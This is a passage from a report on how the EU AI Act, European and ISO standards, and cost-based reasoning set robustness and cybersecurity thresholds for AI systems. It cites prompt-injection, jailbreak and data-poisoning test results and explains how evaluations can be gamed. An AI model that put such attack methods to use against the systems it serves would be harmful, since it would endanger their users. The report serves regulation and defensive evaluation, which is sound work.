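|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Appropriate" | How well the system does its task | The provider chooses one and declares it |
| Robustness | "As resilient as possible" | Errors, faults and inconsistencies that nobody intended | None named |
| Cybersecurity | "Resilient", with measures suited to the risks | Deliberate attacks, including poisoning, evasion and confidentiality attacks | None named |

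The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Article 13 of the EU AI Act also requires the provider to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity it tested. Buyers should therefore get some figures, but providers of similar products can declare different metrics.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the article's terms one by one. In the Act, "robustness" does not include resistance to attacks. The Act therefore treats a classifier's accuracy in fog as robustness and its accuracy on deliberately altered images as cybersecurity. NIST's 2025 taxonomy uses "robustness" only for resistance to attacks, so a company that sells in both the EU and the US may have to file the same test result under different headings.

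The required level is also unclear. "As resilient as possible" sounds stricter than "appropriate". Nolte and colleagues read "appropriate" as the general rule and "as resilient as possible" as its meaning for robustness. On their reading, the Act requires slightly more protection against accidents than against attacks, perhaps because a provider has more control over its own errors than over other people's behaviour. But no provider has to remove every risk, since other articles take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and allow some remaining risk.

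The Act does not define "consistently" either. Researchers often measure consistency by how much a score varies over time, but some variation is unavoidable, and the Act sets no limit on it.

Providers are free to choose a metric, and their choice can hide a serious loss of robustness. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. In the earlier malware detector example, where 1% of files were malicious, halving recall from 90% to 45% would lower accuracy only from 97.9% to 97.5%. A provider that declared only accuracy could therefore report a loss of less than half a percentage point. The Act's documentation rules offer some protection because they require accuracy figures for specific groups of people as well as overall, but those figures would not reveal the loss in this example.

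The Act regulates systems, but most published tests cover models. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers should assess each component separately and then combine the results. Combining them is hard because, in simulation, some stop-sign attacks that usually fooled a car's detector never affected the car. A provider would therefore also need to test the complete system.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Those that pose a "systemic risk" need "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and their providers must carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold based on size, not robustness. Nolte and colleagues found no requirement for these models to withstand unintentional problems such as noisy or unfamiliar data.

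### When the rules apply

In December 2026, Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, and postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as education and employment
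- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules

The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does so is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. For most providers, the standards will probably matter more than the wording of Article 15.

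### The European standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one that August. The relevant standards stand as follows:

| Subject | Standard | State |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
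| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 | Project start listed as 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 | Project start listed as 4 August 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the published standard as the first in support of the Act. The standard covers how a company organises its work, and a company with excellent procedures can still have a fragile model.

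The robustness standard is much further behind. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists a start date for it only 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply, and DIN gives the same date for the accuracy standard. Work on both topics began earlier. Guidelines from AESIA, the Spanish AI regulator, describe a single part on accuracy and robustness, numbered 18229-2. By July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed that number as the part on transparency. The committee therefore seems to have split the joint part in two and started new projects.

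The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is more advanced. It is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure is good enough. It has separate clauses on testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality attacks (including model extraction), and another on what testers should assume the attacker knows. The table of contents has no heading for latency or sponge attacks, although the draft's definition of cybersecurity risk includes loss of availability.

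The draft's "Acceptance criteria" clause might contain pass marks, but it is less than a page long, which leaves little room for different marks for different uses. The draft also lets a provider replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure if it justifies the change in its documentation. This is sensible where no good defence exists, but it leaves the provider with another decision about its own product.

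CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure, meant to speed up publication, that skips the final vote if the comment stage goes well. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, so the first published standard could include a weak test even if someone had objected to it.

After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews it and lists it in the EU's Official Journal only if it accurately reflects the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Following an unlisted standard brings no presumption of compliance.

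Outsiders have limited means of checking how EU standards for AI are developed. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright restricts access to standards, so researchers often use other definitions of robustness. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about the development process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

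### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards on robustness cover only neural networks. CEN-CENELEC's *ISO/IEC TR 24029-1* (2023), the European version of part 1, is an overview. Tamponi and colleagues report that it lists metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and classifies test methods as statistical, formal or empirical. Part 2 covers formal methods, which use proofs, and ISO/IEC (2022) circulated it as a draft before publication.

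Part 3, on statistical methods, comes closest to a usable pass-or-fail procedure. In the draft that ISO/IEC (2025) issued in December 2025, the developer has to:

1. Describe the conditions in which the system will work and the disturbances it should withstand.
2. Set a threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing.
3. Test each disturbance separately where possible, and then test meaningful combinations.
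4. Check the thresholds again if the network moves to different hardware or uses less precise numbers.
5. Repeat the assessment during use, more often for riskier applications.

The draft gives three kinds of result to compare with a threshold: the drop in performance, the percentage of test cases that fail, and the estimated probability that the network breaks a robustness requirement. For example, testers can swap neighbouring letters in a text and count how often the output changes. Two other methods, based on the geometry of the network's data and outputs, are only for comparing networks with each other.

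The draft contains no numerical thresholds. Developers have to derive them from the task, the context and good practice, which may not exist for a new kind of system. They can also wait until the design stage and set the thresholds after measuring baseline performance, which makes it easy to choose thresholds that the network will pass.

Another weakness of the first kind of result is that a classifier with poor initial accuracy can pass, as it can under any measure based only on a drop in performance. The draft treats ordinary performance as a separate property, so a regulator who relied on this test would also need a minimum accuracy.

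A pedestrian detector that works in darkness and in rain separately may still fail on a rainy night. Testing combinations is a practical problem because ten disturbances make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the developer decides which are "meaningful".

### ETSI and NIST

ETSI's technical report TR 104 066, on security testing of AI, describes test methods but doesn't require any of them. The methods include mutation testing, which makes small changes to inputs or models, and differential testing, which gives several systems the same input and checks whether their outputs differ. The report also covers criteria for when to stop testing.

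A stop criterion measures the tests rather than the system. Neuron coverage, for example, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. If the tests activate 950 of 1,000 neurons, coverage is 95%, whether or not the network answered those inputs correctly. High coverage may not even mean good tests. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues found that test sets with higher coverage detected fewer defects.

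ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It requires developers to run security tests before release and recommends independent testers. It sets no maximum evasion rate or extraction fidelity, so a developer could meet the testing requirement with a system that did poorly in the tests.

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary. It recommends that organisations measure performance in conditions similar to actual use, evaluate security and document the results. It states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST's advice on testing agents recommends repeated attacks and separate results for each task, but it does not set a pass mark either.

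### Sectors that tie evidence to severity

Older safety standards start from the harm a failure could cause, and require more evidence as the harm gets worse.

| Field | Standard | Levels | What changes at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | ISO 26262 | A to D, with D the strictest | Lower limits on hardware failures and more thorough software testing |
| Aircraft software | DO-178C | E to A, with A the strictest | 71 objectives to meet, compared with 26 at level D and none at E |
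| Medical software | IEC 62304 | A to C, with C the strictest | A detailed design for every unit of the software |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent harm. A fault gets level D if it could kill someone, the situation arises on most journeys and drivers could hardly control it. If nearly all drivers could control it, the level falls to B. The target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than 10 per billion hours of operation at level D and fewer than 100 at levels B and C.

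These targets do not limit how often a working detector misses a pedestrian, because such a miss involves no fault. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers dangerous behaviour that occurs without a fault and requires the developer to define and justify acceptance criteria, much as ISO/IEC's draft does.

The best-known numerical requirement comes from aviation, where a failure that would cause a catastrophe on a large aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot establish this, since 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, therefore relies on evidence about how engineers wrote and checked the program rather than assigning the software a failure rate.

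That evidence is less useful for neural networks. At level A, testers have to show that each condition in the program's decisions can affect the outcome by itself. Those decisions contain most of the logic in ordinary software, but a neural network's program mainly multiplies and adds. A few images may therefore run almost every line of code, while the behaviour that matters depends on the weights.

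Medical regulators have more experience with error rates, because they already judge diagnostic tests by them. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised an AI that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation. Before their trial of the system, Abràmoff and colleagues set pass marks of recall above 85% and a false-positive rate below 17.5%, and the system achieved 87.2% and 9.3%. Although the pass marks covered only one product and one use, and the trial did not test attacks, the case shows that a regulator can hold a learned model to numbers fixed in advance.

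### A staged rule in Utah

A regulator can also limit what a system may do until evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
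| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The number of patients reviewed determines how much the reviews can show about the error rate. If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions without a mistake, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. Both limits assume that the physician notices every error and that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

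The weekly sample is a weaker check. If it contained 20 prescriptions and 1% of all prescriptions were wrong, it would include a mistake in only about 18% of weeks. It would be better at revealing a sudden large change, for example after a faulty software update.

The pilot also reduces the harm of each error, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. An undetected error rate of 0.6% may be tolerable for an acne cream but would be much harder to defend for a blood thinner. But the stages are designed around ordinary mistakes, and reviewing 500 honest patients would reveal little about how the system handles someone who deliberately misleads it to obtain a prescription.

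### Fixed numbers or open wording

The argument for fixed numerical limits is that an authority can repeat the test and compare the result with the limit, and buyers can compare products. If a rule instead uses a word like "appropriate", the authority has to show that the provider's reasoning was unsound. This matters more because the AI Act lets providers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance without an outside body. A company that chooses the metric, the attack and the threshold, and then judges the result, has an interest in passing. Tamponi and colleagues expect vague standards to lead to arbitrary choices and superficial compliance.

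However, whether a system meets a fixed limit depends on the test used. Suppose a law had limited successful attacks on coding agents to 10% of attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 would have narrowly passed against the older version of Gray Swan's automated attacker and failed badly against the stronger one. Lawmakers would have to specify the attacker as well as the limit, and update both as attacks improve. Developers could also train their models to resist that particular attacker. Nor would a single limit suit every use, since one strict enough for a delivery vehicle would be needlessly strict for an app that sorts holiday photos.

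Open wording avoids these problems. The Act's reference to the state of the art lets the expected level rise without a new law, and a provider can test for the disturbances its own system will face. In an example from Tamponi and colleagues, an epidemiologist's forecasting model may not need the protection against attacks that a self-driving car needs.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), favours a small number of requirements for all sectors but also expects them to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They instead propose shared top-level definitions and principles, with added standards for each field that list the relevant disturbances and tests. A public collection of recommended methods would be easier to update than the standards.

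This would remove much of the developer's freedom to choose an easy test while still allowing different thresholds for different uses. It would work best if developers also had to publish their thresholds before testing, because a justification kept in a company's files is of little use to buyers. But developers could suggest new methods for the collection and would have good reason to suggest ones their products pass, so someone without a product to sell would have to decide which methods to accept.

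## Choosing a threshold from function and impact

Most laws and standards leave the developer to choose and justify a threshold. The usual method is to estimate the loss from each failure, decide how much loss is tolerable and work back to a limit on the metric. The arithmetic is simple, but some of the inputs are very hard to estimate.

### Operating points

A detector's operating point is the probability above which it flags a case. Suppose a false alarm costs a payment company $5 in staff time, a missed fraud costs it $100, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a payment has probability p of being fraudulent, ignoring it costs 100p on average and flagging it costs 5(1 − p). Flagging is cheaper when

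p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) = 5 / 105 = 4.8%

where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN is the cost of a miss (a false negative). *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to Elkan. Under it, the company checks many payments that are probably legitimate. If 1,000 payments each have a 10% chance of being fraudulent, checking them all costs about $4,500 in false alarms, while ignoring them costs about $10,000. The cut-off can also vary from case to case. For a payment where a missed fraud would cost $1,000, it falls to 5/1,005, or 0.5%.

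The rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 10% of the payments given a 10% probability of fraud are fraudulent. Scores that only rank payments by suspicion are not enough, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out. A company without calibrated probabilities can instead try different cut-offs on past payments and keep the one with the lowest total cost. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) derives the same rule but does not account for changes in the data over time, which may make last year's cut-off wrong now.

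Developers of language models face a similar choice. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it chose a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" because of the model's capabilities, while it works to reduce false alarms. This fits the formula, because when a missed attack can do more harm, C_FN rises, the best cut-off falls, and the filter blocks more harmless requests.

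### A limit on successful attacks

A cost-based cut-off works badly against a fraudster who keeps altering a payment until its estimated probability drops below 4.8%, because the estimates are then no longer calibrated. The owner also needs a limit on the evasion rate, e. If attackers make λ attempts a year and each success does harm H, the expected annual loss is λ × e × H. Keeping this within a tolerable loss R requires

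e ≤ R / (λH)

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The method calculates expected loss from misuse in the same way, from the probability of an attempt, the probability that it succeeds and the average severity.

Suppose two companies use the same model to read images that strangers send. One runs an app that sorts shared photos into albums, and the other runs a system that reads photographed invoices and pays them. An attacker can put misleading text into an image in either case.

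| | Photo-sorting app | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (λ) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harm per success (H) | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| Tolerable loss per year (R) | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Highest tolerable evasion rate | 200%, so no limit is needed | 1% |

The photo app could tolerate every attack succeeding, but the payment system could tolerate only one in 100. For comparison, Anthropic tested browser agents with an automated attacker, which succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. At those rates, the payment system would lose $400,000 a year without the safeguards and $70,000 with them, so it would exceed its limit either way.

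Changing the system may be easier than improving the model. Suppose a person has to approve every payment above $3,000 and catches every fraud among them. H is then at most $3,000, which raises the limit to 1.7%. At an evasion rate of 1.4%, the expected loss is $42,000, which is tolerable.

It is optimistic to assume that reviewers catch everything, and Srivastava would credit a safeguard only with the reduction in harm that tests have demonstrated. In a hypothetical example, failures lead to harm in 12 of 40 tests without a safeguard and in 1 of 80 with it. The observed rate falls from 30% to about 1%, but both samples are small. Srivastava therefore divides the upper confidence limit for the rate with the safeguard by the lower limit for the rate without it, which gives 0.41. By this cautious estimate, the safeguard may remove only 59% of the harm.

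Owners should also be careful about combining safeguards. If one fails 10% of the time and another 20%, both fail in 2% of cases when their failures are independent, but both could fail in up to 10% of cases if the same attacks defeat them.

### How many tests are enough

A measured rate below the limit does not prove that the true rate is below it. If a system fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure:

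p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. The examples below come from *Physical AI* (2026), Srivastava, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

| Independent tests, no failures | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even one failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so proving a 1% limit would take roughly 470 tests instead of 299. The payment system has many more failures than that. Anthropic's results each used about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so a measured rate of 1.4% has an upper limit of 1.8% to 1.9%, even if all the attempts were independent. This is above the payment system's 1.7% limit, so the results are not enough to show that the system complies.

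Independence is the harder condition to meet. In the commissioned test of a coding agent, none of the 720 attacks succeeded. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, according to a company announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. That is ten attempts per scenario, and if all 720 were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%.

But if the agent always falls for the attack in 3% of possible scenarios and never in the others, there is an 11% chance (0.97⁷²) that none of the 72 chosen scenarios is vulnerable. Running each scenario ten times does not reduce that chance. If the 720 runs were independent tests with a 3% failure rate, at least one attack would almost certainly have succeeded.

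Kaur uses a standard correction for this problem. Testers divide the total number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per scenario. ρ measures how closely the results within a scenario are linked, from 0 (no link) to 1 (all ten attempts always have the same result).

| Link within scenarios (ρ) | Equivalent independent tests | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
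| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Kaur cautions that this correction is only approximate. The test also provides no way to estimate ρ, because all 720 results were the same. Other evidence suggests that attempts can be strongly correlated. In the graphical-interface test of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat describes, the success rate after 200 attempts was well below what independent attempts would have given. Without knowing ρ, a cautious buyer should use 4.1%.

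Testers can avoid much of this confusion by reporting results both per attempt and per scenario. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic did this for 129 web environments, with ten attempts at each. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that readers cannot interpret a reported 0% without knowing the number of tests.

Attempts can also influence one another. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting strangers to extract a secret from an email assistant. None of more than 6,000 emails succeeded, so the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate. But the assistant at first processed emails in batches, and obvious attacks early in a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks. When an expert adapts each attack to the previous answer,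 Kaur counts the whole campaign as one test, even if it contains 100 messages.

An upper limit also applies only to the attack tested. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports no successes in 144 tests of a simple attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an upper limit of 2.6%. An automated attack that improved through trial and error succeeded against the same model in 12.6% of cases.

The costs of error can determine how many tests to run as well as where to put the cut-off. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as delaying a safe one, and who starts out thinking the two are equally likely. The regulator should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe fall to 1 to 100 or lower. If "unsafe" means a harmful-output rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, this takes 915 tests with no harmful output. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes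 about 92,000. Benchmarks of any practical size may therefore be too small to justify release when the harms are very rare, and the regulator would need other evidence.

### Which metrics have a natural limit

The same approach does not suit all six metrics.

| Metric | Natural limit | Possible basis for a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Yes, if there is a deadline | Time left before a result becomes useless |
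| Sponge-attack slowdown | Indirectly | The same deadline, or the computing budget |
| Accuracy | No | Cost of errors, or the accuracy of whatever the system replaces |
| Evasion rate | No | Attack frequency, harm and tolerable loss |
| Poisoning percentage | No | Damage caused by a stated amount of poison |
| Extraction fidelity | No | Cost of making a useful copy |

Latency has the clearest limit. If a pedestrian comes into view 20 metres ahead of a vehicle that is moving at 10 metres per second and needs 12 metres to stop, the vehicle has 8 metres, or 800 milliseconds, to process the image and start braking. The largest tolerable slowdown from a sponge attack can then be calculated from this deadline and the attacked stage's share of the total time. How often the system may miss the deadline depends on the harm a miss causes, as with an evasion rate. A chatbot may have no deadline, because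 its users lose patience gradually.

No percentage of poisoned training data is inherently safe. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) cites a case in which 400 poisoned examples among 400 million, or 0.0001%, were enough to put a backdoor in CLIP, a model that links images with text. A model's owner also usually cannot measure the percentage. A more practical threshold would limit the damage from a known number of poisoned examples. For example, it could require that 500 poisoned examples of a stated kind reduce clean accuracy by no more than one point and give the backdoor a success rate below 5%.

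Setting a threshold for extraction fidelity is even harder, because the same score could be evidence of theft or no higher than a model trained without copying would reach. An owner worried about competitors copying the model cheaply could instead require that the best known attack cost more than training a comparable model, although this might not deter someone who wants a copy to prepare evasion attacks.

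### Attack frequency

A tenfold error in the estimate of λ makes the attack limit wrong by a factor of ten. Brink, van Stijn and colleagues note in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, that little is publicly known about which attacks happen in practice. The frequency of attacks can also change suddenly. Irarrázaval's assistant received its thousands of emails after the challenge reached the front page of a popular technology site.

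One way around this is to solve for λ instead. With an evasion rate of 1.4% and a harm of $3,000, the payment system reaches its tolerable loss at 50,000/(0.014 × 3,000), or about 1,190 attempts a year. The company can then judge whether 23 attempts a week is plausible, and restrict the system if it detects more.

Attackers also respond to the defence. Suppose each attempt costs an attacker $10 and a success brings in $3,000. At an evasion rate of 1.4%, the average attempt brings in $42, so attackers have a good reason to make far more than 1,000 attempts. They lose money only if the evasion rate is below 10/3,000, or 0.33%. This limit is much stricter than 1.7%, but it does not require an estimate of λ. Brink and colleagues likewise recommend raising the cost of an attack until it deters the attacker. Deterrence is less useful against people who attack for political reasons or for fun, as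 most of Irarrázaval's visitors presumably did.

### Harm to people, and who bears it

H and R can be measured in money, injuries, hours without service or any other unit that can sensibly be added up. Suppose a delivery company expects ten attempts a year to hide pedestrians from its vehicles, each success has a 5% chance of injuring someone, and the company sets its tolerable rate at one injury per 100 years. The limit on the attack success rate is 0.01/(10 × 0.05), or 2%, and showing that the system meets it would take about 150 independent tests with no successful attack.

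Some harms do not fit even this version. Srivastava advises against pricing loss of dignity, discrimination or damaged trust and adding them to financial losses. Owners should assess these harms separately, and some outcomes should be prohibited however profitable the system is. A supporter of pricing could reply that a company that declines to spend $1 million on preventing one expected injury has already limited what it will pay, and that stating the figure at least lets others challenge it. That is a good argument for openness, but it does not show that the company is entitled to choose the price for other people.

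*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) proposes using the fines regulators are likely to impose as a stand-in for harm to people's rights. Fines are easier to estimate, but they measure what the company pays, so a serious harm that regulators rarely notice would count for almost nothing.

The same problem can arise without any fines. If the payment company makes its customers bear 90% of each loss, its own H falls from $3,000 to $300 and its limit rises from 1.7% to 17%, although attacks do as much damage as before. A fair calculation has to include everyone's losses. Companies have little incentive to do this voluntarily, so it probably requires liability rules or an outside body that sets R. Srivastava's rules for high-consequence systems partly address this by requiring that the person who approves a system is neither its evaluator nor responsible for the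 business it serves, and that the evidence does not come only from the team that built it.

### Averages and trade-offs

Like average accuracy, an overall evasion rate can hide a weakness in one type of task. *GRAD* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 1.43% for an undefended agent, from one success in 70 runs. That success was among the 20 runs in a workplace chat program, a rate of 5%, compared with 0% for banking, travel and office tasks. One success could easily be chance, but the breakdown by task shows the owner where to test further.

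Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, warns that the model that does best on average may not be the one that does best for a marginalised group. Setting a limit for each group avoids this problem but multiplies the testing. Proving a 1% limit for each of ten groups takes 299 tests without a failure per group, or 2,990 in total.

A strict threshold on one metric can also make another worse. Brink and colleagues note that some defences slow a system down, so meeting an evasion limit could make it miss deadlines. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) argues that training agents to resist attacks can make them worse at completing ordinary tasks.

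*NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, found that some trade-offs are avoidable. A fixed list of permitted actions let through 5% of attacks and blocked every useful change that a person had approved. A more flexible set of rules stopped all 240 attacks, with an upper confidence limit of 1.58% on the attack success rate, and allowed all the approved changes. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) reports that attack success differed by 44.4 percentage points while ordinary task success differed by only 0.8. A developer who says that better security would make a product useless should therefore have to show that no better defence is available.

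### Gaming and ageing

When a number decides whether a product can be sold, developers have a reason to improve it by any means. They can choose a weak attack, count repeated attempts as independent tests, underestimate λ or set the threshold after seeing the result. Srivastava and Kaur both want thresholds fixed before testing. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), for example, an automated evaluator made no false detections in 20 independent tests, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on its false detection rate. It passed because the tolerance had been fixed in advance at 20%, but it would have failed with a tolerance of 10%.

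A developer can still train a model on the test after the threshold is fixed, so Kaur also recommends that independent bodies keep some tests secret. Even a score obtained without such training may be a poor guide to robustness, since Meyers found that common robustness metrics do not reliably predict performance against a wider range of attackers.

Better attacks make old measurements of the evasion rate too low. They do not change R/(λH) directly, but they can raise λ by making attacks easier. Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. A major model update would invalidate a test that depended critically on the model, but the owner could keep using evidence about an unrelated payment cap. These rules are untested, and Srivastava acknowledges that they do not cover the accumulated effect of many small updates. A list of components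 also would not reveal a new attack, so owners need to repeat attack tests even when their system has not changed.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid these calculations by using a risk matrix, a grid that combines categories of likelihood and severity. Meyers reproduces one from IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems. This matrix has six levels of likelihood and four of severity, and each combination falls into one of four risk classes.

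Broad categories can put risks in the wrong order. A failure that kills one person once in 9,000 years counts as "probable" and "critical", which puts it in the worst class. A failure that kills 100 people once in 110,000 years counts as "remote" and "catastrophic", which puts it one class lower, even though it causes about eight times as many expected deaths per year.

A risk matrix is quick to use, makes people think about severity, and can help a team decide what to analyse first. It cannot justify an evasion limit of 1% rather than 3%, since both could fall in the same box. Enríquez calls risk matrices ineffective and argues that AI developers, who already work with numbers, should not have to use them, but this is too strong when the numbers would be guesses.

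### As low as reasonably practicable

A fixed limit gives an owner no reason to improve a system once it has passed. British safety law avoids this by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". An owner has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next improvement is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Suppose a new safeguard would cut the payment system's evasion rate from 1.4% to 1.0%. With 1,000 attempts a year and $3,000 of harm per successful evasion, it would prevent $12,000 of losses a year. If it costs $8,000 a year, the company should install it even though the expected loss is already tolerable. If it costs $30,000 a year, the decision depends on whether a cost of 2.5 times the benefit is "grossly" disproportionate.

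The main objection is that this leaves the owner to judge its own costs and benefits, using the same uncertain λ. But unlike a fixed limit, the standard rises automatically as safeguards become cheaper. The two work best together, with a fixed limit that no system may exceed and a duty to make reasonable improvements below it.

### Value-at-risk models

An expected loss can hide very bad years. Value at risk, a measure from finance, is the loss that a company has a stated probability of not exceeding, such as 95% over one year.

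Enríquez applies this to an attack that poisons an AI system used to rank people. The simulation covers 1,000 years and draws random values from ranges, such as one to ten attacks a year and fines of $4,000 to $14,000. The average annual loss is $55,884, and the value at risk at 95% is $81,589. Enríquez calculates these figures after discarding the lowest and highest 10% of results because the extremes are unstable, but this removes the worst years, which a measure of bad outcomes should describe. The 95% point of the remaining results is only the 86% point of the full set, so about one simulated year in seven had losses above $81,589.

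Value at risk can also exclude a disastrous loss. The payment system faces 1,000 attempts a year, with an evasion rate of 1.4% and a harm of $3,000 per success. The attempts might be independent, or they might all use one method that either always works or never does.

| | Independent attempts | One shared method |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $42,000 | $42,000 |
| Value at risk, 95% | About $60,000 | $0 |
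| Chance of losing $3 million in a year | Practically zero | 1.4% |

With a shared method, the value at risk is zero because the company loses nothing in 98.6% of years. Calculating it at the 99% level would reveal the danger here, but would not if the method had a 0.5% chance of working. Srivastava would use value at risk only where good evidence supports the whole distribution of losses. Otherwise, the owner should describe a severe but plausible scenario, such as every attack succeeding for a week, and work out whether the company and its customers could withstand it.

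### Composite scores

A composite score combines several metrics into one number, which makes products easy to rank. Lukas and Kerschbaum measure how well a defence repairs a backdoored image classifier by subtracting the attack success rate from clean accuracy. A classifier with 95% accuracy and 20% attack success scores 75 points, as does one with 75% accuracy and no successful attacks. The first might suit the photo app, but the second might suit neither company. Because the best balance depends on the use, Lukas and Kerschbaum do not name one and recommend looking at the full range of trade-offs.

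Srivastava rejects all composite scores, partly because strong evidence in one area should not compensate for missing evidence in another. For example, fast responses do not make a payment system's fraud losses tolerable. The best argument for composite scores is that every purchase involves weighing different qualities, and a published formula is more open than a private judgement.

Some combined metrics are also well founded. Expected loss combines attack frequency, evasion rate and harm, using weights that come from the situation rather than personal preference. Counting answers that are both correct and on time is similarly reasonable, because a user needs both. For metrics without a common unit, a buyer can set a separate minimum for each and compare only the systems that meet them all.
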